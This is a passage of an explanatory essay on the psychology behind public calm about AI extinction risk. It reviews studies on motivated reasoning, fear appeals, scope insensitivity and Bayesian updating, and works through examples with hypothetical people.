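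Punit Shah and colleagues set out this and other objections in 2016. Sharot's group responded the next year with new tests and still found the bias. In 2022 some of the critics found the same lopsided pattern for events that were neither good nor bad, which optimism can't explain. Because the bias is disputed, it is weak support for any claim about AI.

The experiment also differs from the AI case because its participants learned an average risk and could think of reasons why they were safer than other people. Nobody knows the true probability of extinction from AI, and a person who expects extinction can't expect to be an exception.

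The campaign group PauseAI argues in *The difficult psychology of existential risk* that people are especially prone to denial about their own deaths. Psychologists have studied a similar theory extensively. One of the best-known experiments suggested that thinking about death makes Americans defend their country more strongly. When 21 laboratories repeated it for the Many Labs 4 project, they found no such effect, although some supporters of the theory dispute the analysis.

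Fear of death also doesn't explain why people would be calm about AI in particular. It should make them equally calm about nuclear war, but Americans readily name that as a likely cause of human extinction.

### Income, careers and pride

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, said he was most frustrated when people seemed to be fooling themselves because they owned shares in an AI company. But he had noticed that many people with no financial stake also saw no serious problem, and he doubted that money was the main reason.

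Field's survey of AI experts somewhat supports his doubt, since respondents in industry agreed only slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated. But only about 18 respondents worked in industry, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect of money. Evan Hubinger is paid by Anthropic and still put the risk above 10%.

Careers may influence what people say and do more than what they believe. Bengio said that many of his students seem to agree that AI is dangerous, but think about their salaries and families when they choose a job. PauseAI quotes the computer scientist Jeff Clune as saying it was "almost dangerous from a career perspective to admit you were worried". A researcher who keeps quiet for that reason hasn't deceived himself, and only people who don't know him well would think he was unconcerned.

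Bengio thinks that people who have publicly said AI will be fine find it hard to back down, because they want to feel good about what they said. If so, a researcher who reassures journalists for the sake of his career could come to believe his own reassurances.

Pride in one's expertise would work differently, by making people underestimate what AI can do. Keren Shahar, who teaches people to use AI, describes talking to a chief executive who managed a thousand employees in her Ynetnews opinion piece *Why even the smartest minds are in denial about AI*. He seemed open to the subject until he suddenly declared that AI was hype, a toy that had written total nonsense for him the day before. Shahar thinks people like him look for AI's errors to reassure themselves that their own skills are still special.

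Bengio's first reaction to ChatGPT fits this description. But the chief executive may have been right about what he saw, and Shahar has a motive of her own, since she earns her living from people who think AI is worth learning.

The psychologist Paul Bloom has said that asking academics about ChatGPT is like asking taxi drivers about Uber. The comparison is partly fair, since people whose work AI threatens often have the most reason to be biased about it. But like taxi drivers, who know a lot about carrying passengers, they know their work well, and they are often the people who know best where AI fails at it.

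### Whether intelligence helps

Shahar also claims that smarter people are better at finding brilliant arguments against facts that threaten them. This is an appealing explanation for why intelligent people would ignore AI, and a famous experiment supports it.

*Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2013) describes a study of 1,111 Americans. The researchers measured each participant's numeracy, or skill at reasoning with numbers, and then asked them to interpret a small table. For some participants, the table showed the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream.

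| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

People who used the cream were less likely to get better (75%) than those who didn't (84%), though the cream can seem to work because 223 is much the largest number. Other participants saw the same numbers labelled as data on whether crime had fallen or risen in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns. The researchers also swapped the column headings for half of the participants, so that the correct answer was sometimes welcome to liberals and sometimes to conservatives.

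The version published four years later (Kahan 2017) reports that 59% of all participants chose the wrong answer. Among the most numerate tenth, 75% were right about the skin cream but only 57% about the gun ban. Numeracy helped liberals much more when the correct answer was that the ban had reduced crime, and conservatives much more when the correct answer was that it had increased crime.

Kahan's explanation is that everyone is tempted by the quick, wrong answer, but people look again only if they dislike it, and the numerate ones who do so find the mistake. The most numerate liberals and conservatives therefore disagreed most about what the same numbers meant.

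The result for the most numerate tenth depends on only about 55 people, because around half of the 1,111 participants saw the gun version. Ballarini and Sloman reported in 2017 that they had failed to replicate the effect, though a guest post that year on the website of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, disputed whether their study was a proper replication. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample chosen to represent the American population.

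The objection from the 1970s applies here too. Someone who already has good evidence that gun bans reduce crime should check carefully any table that suggests the opposite, whatever they would like to be true. Separating the effect of a wish from the effect of a prior belief takes a different kind of experiment.

Intelligent people are probably about as prone to motivated reasoning as anyone else. Keith Stanovich and Richard West found that people's tendency to favour arguments for their own side had little connection with intelligence, and the evidence that intelligence makes motivated reasoning worse is shaky. Tomas can write a longer defence of his estimate than Ruth could, which makes him harder to argue with but doesn't make his estimate more likely to be wrong.

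### Loyalty to a group

Kahan thinks people protect beliefs that matter to their group because they have more to lose by abandoning them than by keeping them. One voter's opinion about gun bans has almost no effect on crime, but that voter could lose friends by holding an opinion the group rejects. Kahan uses the term "identity-protective cognition" for reasoning that protects a person's standing in this way. Bengio made a similar point about AI, telling TIME that people are very good at holding inconsistent beliefs when this helps them save face or fit into a group.

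Kumar, Themelis and colleagues think that hostility to AI has become a badge of this kind for many academics, writers and artists on the left. It shows that a person is morally serious and on the right side, and anyone who disagrees may face a pile-on. The group then welcomes weak arguments along with strong ones. One example Kumar and colleagues give is the worry about chatbots' effect on the climate. They estimate that a year of heavy use adds about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide to the average American's 14 tonnes.

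In a group like that, admitting that AI is good at something can sound like advertising for the companies that sell it. Members may prefer to say that it only predicts text and understands nothing, which makes the idea that it could cause extinction sound ridiculous. Some people have even dismissed real footage of Chinese humanoid robots as AI-generated, although this assumes that AI can make convincing videos. A few of them may just have been careful, since some robot footage is fake.

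The polls suggest that most people on the left don't reason this way. As liberals grew more hostile to AI, their worry about extinction rose sharply. It should have fallen if hostility led them to dismiss the danger. For many people, disliking AI may make it easier to believe that it could kill everyone. Denying AI's abilities could still be common in particular circles, such as a university department or a group of illustrators, without affecting a national average.

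Kumar and colleagues don't treat any of this as a refutation, and they list human extinction among the concerns about AI that people should take more seriously.

### Disliking the cure

People may also dismiss a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay called this solution aversion in 2014. They gave Republicans a scientific statement about how much temperatures would rise during this century, along with a possible remedy. When the remedy was government regulation, such as a tax on carbon emissions, 22% accepted the statement, compared with 55% when it was free-market innovation. Democrats' answers depended much less on the remedy. But in another experiment, supporters of gun control played down the danger from violent burglars when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

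Many of the remedies for AI risk, such as banning research, limiting computing power and letting inspectors into data centres, would bother an economist who believes in free markets. If they bother Tomas, he might find the danger more plausible when his friend proposes a large prize for safety research instead.

Solution aversion can also come from distrust rather than wishful thinking. Someone who thinks campaigners invent emergencies to get policies they already wanted has a reason to distrust a warning that comes with such a policy. A Republican who reasoned this way could have given the same answers in Campbell and Kay's experiment without wanting climate change to be untrue.

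The investor Marc Andreessen could serve as an example of almost every motive in this section. His firm invests in AI companies, so he had a financial interest. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he likened believers in the danger to an apocalyptic cult and opposed the restrictions they wanted. He also argued that AI is not alive and therefore doesn't want anything. Whether that argument is sound doesn't depend on his motives.

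### The same motive on both sides

Tomas's friend thinks having daughters keeps Tomas calm. Bengio says thinking about his children made him worried. If having children can explain either reaction, knowing that Tomas has children doesn't show why he is calm.

The other motives can be turned round just as easily.

| Motive | How it could make people calm | How it could make people worried |
|---|---|---|
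| Fear | They avoid the subject | They can't stop reading about it |
| Income | They own shares in an AI company | They sell books or raise money by warning about AI |
| Pride | They don't want a machine to match their skills | They want their own work to be the most important in the world |
| Loyalty | Their friends think the danger is silly | Their friends think it is urgent |
| Dislike | They dislike the people who want AI banned | They dislike the people who sell it |

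An explanation is useful only if it makes a prediction that could fail. Kunda made one when she predicted that heavy caffeine users would doubt the article if they were women, but not if they were men. A similar test for AI would compare people who know equally much about it but have different amounts to lose. Field's survey allows a rough version of this comparison, and the small difference it found between industry and academic researchers doesn't give the charge much support.

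People worried about AI don't always hold themselves to that standard. PauseAI advises its supporters not to get angry with people who call AI safety a cult or a conspiracy, because the accusation may come from fear and denial. The advice is kind, but it also makes critics easy to ignore.

Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher who has spent years studying cognitive biases, accepts that both sides have motives but thinks the pressure towards disbelief is stronger. People who have predicted disaster want to be proved right and to stay loyal to their friends, and some members of the public fear change. But Herd says that most people who expect disaster love technology. They think that AI could quickly make the world much better if it went well, and might save them and their families from disease and death. He is hugely tempted to overrate the arguments that AI is safe so that he can finally say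 "let's build it". People who argue against building something they badly want are probably not doing so out of wishful thinking.

That is a good defence of the people Herd has in mind, though it relies on his own report of what tempts him. The defence doesn't apply to an illustrator who hates AI and expects to lose work to it. About half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, so much of the public may feel pressure towards alarm instead.

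Even an enthusiast's wishes can raise their estimate of the risk as well as lower it. A person who longs for a cure for ageing has a reason to believe both that superintelligence will come soon and that it will be safe. In Tomas's table, the first belief might raise the chance that AI far surpasses humans from 50% to 90%, while the second might halve the chance that it has dangerous goals, so the total would fall by only a tenth.

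Herd also says that accusing one side of motivated reasoning sounds hostile and could turn the question into a feud, but that people who think it is common and never mention it are hiding part of what they believe. He suggests always mentioning the other side's motives too.

People have told Wiblin that he has read too much science fiction, or that he wants to believe his safety work matters. He has never found this persuasive, so he doubts that similar remarks would persuade anyone else, even when he privately believes them. Bengio agreed, and said that worried people have to answer the objections one by one, which is a lot of work and, in his experience, not very effective.

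## Believing the risk is real without feeling it or acting on it

Ingrid already thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will wipe people out. If a friend answered every objection to that figure, she would agree and go back to work. Either she doesn't feel what she believes, or she sees no point in acting on it. If she sees no point in acting, that may be a good reason to carry on as before.

Many people give estimates like hers. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people how likely humanity is to die out this century from any cause. The median answer was 5% among 185 Americans and 15% among 143 people in China. When asked about extinction by itself, 63% of the Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction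 came sixth, just behind law and order. Similarly, voters who expect AI to cause extinction mostly leave it out of their top two issues. The rankings for extinction varied more than random placement would produce, so many people must have put it near the top and many others near the bottom.

### Far away and hard to picture

According to construal-level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed, people think about distant events in abstract terms and near ones in detail. Someone invited to a wedding next year might picture celebrating with friends, but by the day before they are thinking about parking and shoes. Events can be distant because they are far off in time or space, happen to other people, or may never happen. Extinction from AI is uncertain, probably some years away and unlike anything Ingrid has experienced, so she is likely to think of it abstractly.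 Abstract harms tend to move people less.

*The As-If Machine* (2026) tested whether personal detail makes a risk feel closer. Participants used AI to simulate how a future problem, such as a satellite failure, would affect their own lives. In two experiments, they felt closer to the risk than people who had read an expert's description, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations, which means the average simulation user felt closer to it than about 64% of the readers. Some participants discovered how much they relied on satellites for payments and navigation.

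The simulation affected their political views less reliably. Compared with the expert's description, it raised support for protecting satellites by 0.54 standard deviations, but support for science funding by only 0.16. Extinction from AI would be harder to simulate, because nobody knows how it would happen.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had this difficulty even while studying the danger. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023), he recalls that when he thought about nuclear war he imagined charred cities, but when he thought about AI he imagined nanobots, which he wasn't good at imagining. At an Oxford research institute, he once asked somebody how to picture AI killing people, and the answer was "whirling knives".

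Carlsmith used to treat his calm as a sign that the argument might be wrong. He still thinks people who don't feel or act on a belief should wonder why. But he now gives less weight to his gut feelings, because people can also feel calm about things nobody doubts. Everyone knows they will die, yet a doctor's estimate in months can still come as a shock. He also felt surprised by new language models, even though they were about as good as he had expected.

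### Fear that people can see coming

Suppose Ingrid puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10%. She also thinks there is a 60% chance that she will live to see AI that clearly outclasses people at science and persuasion, and that she would then put the risk at 30%. Even if she would otherwise put it at zero, her estimate today should be at least 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%. Either her 10% is too low, or she is wrong about how she would react.

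A person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely they are to hold each one. So nobody should think their estimate has more than a 50% chance of ever doubling, or more than a 10% chance of ever rising tenfold. If Tomas is at 0.1%, he should be at least 99% sure that he will never reach 10%. If he can easily imagine a demonstration next year that would take him to 10%, he should raise his estimate now.

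Carlsmith noticed that he had broken this rule. In 2021 he published estimates of a 5% risk by 2070 and a 65% chance that someone would build the relevant kind of AI by then. If the danger depended on such AI, his estimates implied that he would put the risk at about 8% once it existed. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant when he faced a machine that could outthink people. He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

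People can expect to become slightly more worried in the future without making a mistake. Carlsmith, crediting Katja Grace, gives the example of a boat on a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. The passengers will probably see no sign and raise their estimate to 10%, but the 20% chance that it will fall to zero keeps the average at 8%. Similarly, somebody who thinks that powerful AI is likely but probably safe can expect to become slightly more worried as it gets closer.

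People also shouldn't always trust their later selves. A nervous flyer knows that a crash will seem much more likely during take-off, but has no reason to raise their estimate of the risk while still at home. Carlsmith trusts his future self about AI because he will have seen more of it by then, though he admits that this is a judgement call. The rule also applies to pessimists. Someone who is 99% sure of extinction should think there is at most a 2% chance that their confidence will ever drop to 50%.

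The rule applies to Ingrid's probabilities, not her feelings. She may know she will grieve when her father dies, and she isn't making a mistake by not grieving now. In the same way, she could expect to be terrified of AI in ten years while still putting the risk at 10%, as she does now, and sleep well in the meantime.

### Other worries and very large numbers

Ingrid may also be busy worrying about something else. *There’s been a shift in how we think about climate change* traces the phrase "finite pool of worry" to the psychologist Elke Weber, who used it in 2006 for the idea that people can cope with only so many threats at once, so growing worry about one should reduce their worry about the others.

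The pandemic let researchers test whether a new worry displaces older ones. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino, Weber and colleagues (2023) tracked people's attention and worries in six metropolitan areas in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. In Britain, 1,858 people answered a survey in April 2019 and again in June 2020. Their concern about climate change had hardly diminished, and they rated it a bigger threat than COVID-19. There is some evidence for displacement, though, since tweets about climate change became less fearful and angry as COVID-19 cases rose.

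A finite pool of attention could explain much of Ingrid's behaviour. A difficult client or a sick parent could keep her from thinking about AI for a month without changing her 10% estimate or how worried she would tell a pollster she was.

When she does think about the danger, the number of lives at stake may make little difference to how she feels. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to stop birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average was $80 for saving 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. But the researchers also told people that even 200,000 birds were only about 2% of the bird population, so some may have considered all three losses minor.

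Coleman and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how likely human extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. To make the scale of extinction clearer, they first asked half of the participants the same question about the death of everyone in a city of a million people. The median answer for extinction was 9.5% in that group and 20% in the other. But the world has 8 billion people, 8,000 times as many as the city, so if only expected deaths mattered, somebody who would give top priority to a 20% risk to the city should do the same for a 0.0025% risk to the world.

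Thinking about the city also didn't make people give extinction more priority relative to health care, education and other issues. In another experiment, Coleman and colleagues spent 10 to 15 minutes teaching people to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. The lesson didn't change their priorities either. The median estimate of the risk was 5% among those who took the lesson and 12% among those who didn't. People may not use such calculations to decide how much they care about a problem, and may produce the numbers only when asked. They may also think they owe more to people who are suffering now.

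### Whether extinction is worse than near-extinction

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everyone who thinks extinction is bad will rank them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit thought the difference between the second and third was greater than the difference between the first and second, because survivors could rebuild civilisation and have descendants for a very long time. He expected most people to disagree. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted these outcomes for their experiments in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*.

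He was right about most people. The table gives the share who thought the last step was bigger, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

| Version of the question | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes, with no further comment | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| The victims become unable to have children, but nobody is killed | 47% | 29% |
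| With a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| With a promise that survivors will eventually build a far better world | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and overlook the future that extinction would prevent. But anyone who cares mainly about the victims should also find the first step worse, as the majority did, even if they have considered that future. In a world of 8 billion, the first step kills 6.4 billion people and the second kills another 1.6 billion.

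These results can explain why Ingrid might see AI as one possible catastrophe among several, but not why she is calm, since the death of 80% of humanity is bad enough to worry about. They also don't explain well why clever people in particular are unconcerned. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, and 37% of Oxford students did even without prompting.

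### A threat without a remedy

Ingrid may have been frightened when she first arrived at 10%, then stopped being afraid because she could do nothing about it. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, describes how this could happen. When people hear a warning, they first judge how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems slight, they ignore it. Witte's example is radon, a radioactive gas that can build up in houses and cause lung cancer. Testing for it was simple and cheap, but few Americans did it because they didn't think they were in danger.

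If a threat seems serious, people consider whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out. As long as they think they can cope, they try to control the danger. Once the threat seems more than they can handle, they try to control their fear instead, by not thinking about the danger, denying it or resenting the person who warned them. A more frightening message then makes them less likely to act.

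A poll near two French nuclear sites after the Chernobyl accident suggests that people do want a remedy. Only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what would protect them if one happened. A friend who explains to Ingrid why the risk is really 20% is giving her the kind of information that fewer people in the poll wanted.

Witte's model would fit someone who avoids information about AI because it is upsetting, but it fits Ingrid less well if she will happily discuss her 10% over lunch. The evidence also goes against the model's most dramatic prediction, that frightening people without offering a remedy will backfire. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples, totalling more than 27,000 participants. On average, frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction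 by 0.29 standard deviations. The effect was 0.43 when the message assured people that the response would work or that they could carry it out, and still 0.21 when it didn't. Very frightening messages worked about as well as moderately frightening ones.

A stricter analysis gave Witte's theory more support. In *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) included only experiments that varied the threat and the remedy separately and measured what people actually did. In the six they found, a greater threat changed behaviour only when people had an effective response that they could carry out.

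Assuring people that a response works seems to be more useful than assuring them that they can do it. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, found an average effect of 0.35 when messages included assurance that the response would work and 0.18 when they didn't address this. Telling people they could carry out the response made no clear difference (0.29 with it and 0.31 without). Ingrid already knows how to write to her MP. If the same pattern holds for AI, telling her how easy it is won't help, but evidence that such letters change policy might.

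That evidence would have to overcome a common doubt that ordinary people can do much about the risk. On a scale from 1 to 7, Coleman and colleagues' participants rated governments' power to reduce extinction risks at 5.8 and an ordinary citizen's at 3.0. About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín analysed were about health, where people can often protect themselves, for example by getting vaccinated. Messages about environmental and social problems, which are more like AI because individuals can do less to protect themselves, had an average effect of only 0.06.

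### One in a billion

Ingrid may be right to doubt her own influence. Suppose 10 million people each put 20 hours into a campaign for safer AI and together cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%. Each person's equal share of that reduction is one in a billion.

The campaign is worth almost nothing to Ingrid as a way of protecting herself. The British government values preventing a road death at roughly £2 million. At that rate, a one-in-a-billion cut in her chance of dying is worth a fifth of a penny, and if her time is worth £200 an hour, the campaign costs her £4,000. But extinction would also kill everybody else. Across 8 billion people, the same cut would save an expected eight lives, worth £16 million at the government's rate, without counting anyone yet to be born.

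What she should do therefore depends on how much she cares about strangers.

| How much Ingrid cares about a stranger's life | Value of her effort to her |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.2p |
| A millionth as much as her own | £16 |
| A thousandth as much as her own | £16,000 |
| As much as her own | £16 million |

The effort is worth £4,000 to her if she values a stranger's life at one four-thousandth of her own. Most people would probably say they care more than that, although few spend their money accordingly.

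A purely selfish person has no reason to join a campaign against AI risk, however much they believe in the danger. If Ingrid's life is valued at £2 million, removing a 10% risk of death would be worth £200,000 to her, but nobody can sell her that. She would get the same protection whether or not she joined the campaign, so she may as well let others do the work. Schubert and colleagues mention this free-rider problem as a reason societies spend too little on preventing catastrophes. The usual solution is for a government to make everybody contribute. Without contradicting herself, Ingrid could tell a pollster that the government should act, vote for a party that promises to, and do nothing else about AI.

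Inaction is harder for an unselfish person to justify, but it is still possible because the one-in-a-billion figure is invented and nobody knows the true one. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the best charities it has found can save a life for roughly $5,000, so Ingrid could expect to save about one life by giving them her £4,000 instead. Campaigning would be eight times better than that if it cut the risk by one in a billion, but slightly worse if it cut the risk by one in ten billion.

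The campaign might also do harm, for instance by slowing a careful company and letting a careless one overtake it. Suppose there is a 55% chance that Ingrid's share of the work lowers the risk by one in a billion and a 45% chance that it raises it by the same amount. The number of lives she can expect to save then falls from eight to 0.8, and she would again save more by giving to the charities. An altruist who can't tell which policies would make AI safer could reasonably give to the charities and leave AI to people who know more.

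The same arithmetic can also favour acting. Influence varies widely around the average, and a civil servant who drafts rules for AI companies, or an engineer who works at one, may have thousands of times as much as Ingrid. For them, "one person can't make a difference" is a much weaker excuse. Even Ingrid could spend half an hour on a letter instead of 20 hours on campaigning. The letter would cost her £100, and it would need to save only about a fortieth of a life to match what the charities could do with the money.

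### Worry as a separate question

None of these calculations includes worry, because worrying doesn't change the risk. If Ingrid set up a monthly donation to an AI safety group and then forgot about it, she would do more good than someone who stays up reading about extinction but never acts.

Worry can still be useful if it makes people look for something to do, or if it shows their friends that the subject is worth taking seriously. Otherwise, it only makes people unhappy about a catastrophe that, by Ingrid's own estimate, will probably never happen. Carlsmith wants people's estimates to account for fear they can predict they will feel, but he doesn't think making the danger more vivid is always productive.

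A friend who wants Ingrid to be more frightened may be asking for the wrong thing. Her calm makes sense whether she is selfish or cares about strangers, but if she cares about strangers, she needs a reason for her inaction. She might say she gives her spare money to malaria charities, or that she has looked for a way to help with AI and found none she trusts. If she has never looked, spending an hour finding out what a solicitor could usefully do would cost her £200.

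## How to tell the explanations apart

When someone reads a warning about AI and is no more worried than before, an observer can't tell why from the reaction alone. Suppose Ingrid and Tomas read the same warning, and only Ingrid becomes more worried. Tomas may not want to know about the danger, he may have started from a much lower estimate of it, or he may think that the person who gave the warning would have given it whether or not the danger was real.

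### Three ways to end up at 10%

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. In its odds form, it is

*odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio*

Ingrid starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that AI will wipe people out, or odds of 1:9. Hearing a warning that she thinks is four times as likely if that is true as if it is false would raise her odds to 4:9, or about 31%.

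To allow for wishes, the formula needs another term:

*odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio × motive factor*

The motive factor is 1 for a person with no preference, less than 1 for someone who wants the danger to be unreal, and more than 1 for someone who wants to have been right that the danger is real. A motivated person in effect counts a wish as extra evidence.

Three of Ingrid's colleagues hear the same warning. Nadia thinks the source would have said it whether or not it was true, Owen badly wants it to be false, and Petra was already more doubtful than the others before she heard it.

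| | Estimate before | Likelihood ratio | Motive factor | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingrid | 10% | 4 | 1 | 31% |
| Nadia | 10% | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| Owen | 10% | 4 | ¼ | 10% |
| Petra | 2.7% | 4 | 1 | 10% |

Given what Nadia thinks of the source, 10% is the right answer, even if it makes her look stubborn. She could be wrong about the source's honesty or expertise, but she could make that mistake without wanting any particular conclusion to be true.

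Asking for everyone's estimate before and after the warning would identify Petra, whose estimate rose. It wouldn't distinguish Nadia from Owen, whose estimates both stayed at 10%. A friend could ask them what they think of the source, but Owen's opinion of it may itself be biased. In *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, Little uses a formal model to show how a wish to reach one conclusion can also distort beliefs about related matters. For example, a voter who wants to think well of a politician may come to think badly of the newspapers that report on them. Owen may likewise have sincerely decided that the source is unreliable, in which case he would give the same answer as Nadia.

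Researchers who study opinions about climate change have the same difficulty. American Democrats are much more likely than Republicans to believe that human activity is a primary cause of it, and a popular explanation is that Republicans reject evidence they don't like. In *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019), the political scientists Druckman and McGrath argue that the evidence fits another explanation equally well, in which everyone is trying to be accurate but people disagree about which evidence is credible. A Republican who distrusts climate scientists would be in Nadia's position. Motivated reasoning could still be common, but their argument means that much of the evidence people cite for it can't show how common it is.

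Randomised experiments don't necessarily solve the problem. In a typical one, researchers randomly assign people to read evidence that either suits their party or doesn't, and treat a less favourable response to the unwelcome evidence as a sign of motivated reasoning. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that common designs like this often undermine that conclusion, because prior beliefs could explain the same response, as in the gun-ban experiment.

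Two people can even move in opposite directions after reading the same thing while both reason well. If an AI company publishes a frightening report about its own model, a worried reader at 60% might think companies admit to a danger only when they can't hide it, and give the report a likelihood ratio of 4. A sceptic at 10% might think companies exaggerate danger when they have little else to promote, and give it a ratio of ½. The first reader rises to 86% and the second falls to about 5%, so the gap grows from 50 percentage points to about 80, and neither has broken Bayes' rule. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) used diagrams of which beliefs bear on which others to work out when this should happen. They also found cases in which the same evidence should make both people less sure.

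### An experiment that isolates the wish

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) fixed the likelihood ratio at 1, so a person with no motive should learn nothing.

Thaler asked about 1,000 Americans questions such as what the murder and manslaughter rate was in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency, given that it was 54 per million people in 2008. Each participant gave a guess that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then read a message saying that the answer was greater or less than their guess. The message came at random from a source called True News, which was always right, or one called Fake News, which was always wrong. Thaler didn't tell participants which source it came from, and asked them to estimate the chance that it was True News.

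A man whose median guess is 50 reads that the answer is greater. He thinks there is a 50% chance that the answer is above 50, so he should expect True News to send that message half the time. Fake News would send it whenever the answer was below 50, which he should also expect half the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.5, or 1, and it is the same if the message is "less". If he still trusts "greater" more than he would have trusted "less", his existing beliefs about murder can't be the reason, because his median already reflects them. His opinion of real newspapers can't be the reason either, because both sources are invented.

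Republicans might want a high answer and Democrats a low one. On nine political topics, participants thought messages that suited their party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages that didn't. The gap appeared on eight of the nine topics and was larger among strong partisans. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and got the same result.

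Participants also trusted Fake News more than True News on these topics, by 6 percentage points. Somebody who wants the murder rate to be high has probably guessed too high already, so the True News message will usually be that the answer is lower, which they don't want to hear. Participants did not trust Fake News more on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States.

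Participants showed the bias even though they had a reason to be honest. Accurate answers raised their chance of winning $10 on top of a $3 fee, and everyone knew that they would see the correct answers before they left. Half of the participants also made a second guess after the message, and they moved towards their party's preferred answer more often than away from it, as though they believed what they had said and weren't just giving up a little money to cheer for their party. It is harder to rule out the innocent possibility that people guessed hastily the first time, and moved towards what they really thought when a second screen made them think again. Thaler found no sign that they thought for longer about welcome messages, which took them 14.6 seconds on average, compared with 14.8 for unwelcome ones.

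A gap of 9 points corresponds to a motive factor of about 1.2 for welcome messages and 1 ÷ 1.2 for unwelcome ones. If Owen's wish were only that strong, the warning would take him from 10% to 27%, close to Ingrid's 31%. Only a much stronger wish would keep him at 10%. But if Owen hears eight warnings and discounts each by a factor of 1.2, the combined discount is more than a factor of four, enough to cancel the whole effect of one warning. Political wishes may also be weaker or stronger than the wish that one's children will survive.

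Higher income and more education made little difference to the size of the bias. *Bayesian or biased?* compared participants' political beliefs, after they had seen new evidence, with those of an unbiased reasoner. Participants who did better on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the unbiased answer, and the paper found little evidence that analytic thinking made political bias worse. An acquaintance's intelligence is therefore poor evidence that their calm comes from a hidden wish.

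### Running it on AI

Thaler's design works for almost any factual question with a numerical answer, so researchers could use it to find out whether people want AI to be weak. For instance, they could ask on what percentage of real freelance projects Anthropic's newest model matched or beat a human professional in November 2026 (the answer is 41.3%). Ruth might give a median guess of 5% and then read that the answer is greater. If she has no preference and knows that the two sources are equally likely, she should put the chance of True News at 50%. If she said 40% instead, that would be weak evidence that she would rather AI were bad at this, because people also get confused about medians and sources. The researchers would need hundreds of participants and some questions that nobody has feelings about.

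Researchers would also need to decide in advance which answers people want. Professional translators may hope that AI is bad at translating and not care how well it reads X-rays, while radiologists may feel the opposite. If researchers asked both groups about both fields, and each group distrusted good results for AI mainly in its own field, a wish to protect their own work could explain the pattern much better than a general dislike of AI.

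Messages from True News can't be used to test beliefs about extinction, because somebody has to know the answer to write them, and nobody knows whether AI will wipe people out. Researchers also can't look up the correct probability to tell a participant that theirs is too high or too low. Nor can they reward accuracy with a bonus, because a participant who correctly predicted extinction would not be alive to collect it.

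The closest substitute would be a question about other people's opinions, such as what risk the median AI researcher gave in the 2023 survey. The answer is 5%. If Tomas guessed 3%, and then had more trust in a message that the answer was below 3% than in one that it was above, he would seem to want the experts to think the risk is low.

Even that wouldn't show that the wish had produced his own estimate. Tomas reached 0.05% by multiplying answers of 50%, 5%, 10% and 20%. If a wish of the strength that Thaler measured had acted once on each answer, lowering its odds by a factor of 1.2, correcting for it would raise the total to about 0.09%. His worried friend's estimate is 20%, so the wish would account for very little of their disagreement.

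### What successful persuasion reveals

Another approach is to give unconcerned people arguments and see who changes their mind. Surveys can also track how many people think of AI as an extinction risk without being prompted. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports surveys in which Americans listed three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years. The share who named AI, robots or computers rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. Each sample was only about 300 people from an online panel, but the latest rise is larger than chance would normally produce. The group suspects that faster AI progress and a summer of news about misbehaving AI systems caused it.

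The share who named AI unprompted doubled between April 2023 and December 2025, but in YouGov's polls the share who said they were concerned was almost the same in the spring of 2026 as in April 2023. More people evidently had the idea in mind, but no more of them found it worrying. This counts against the view that people are unconcerned simply because they haven't heard of the idea.

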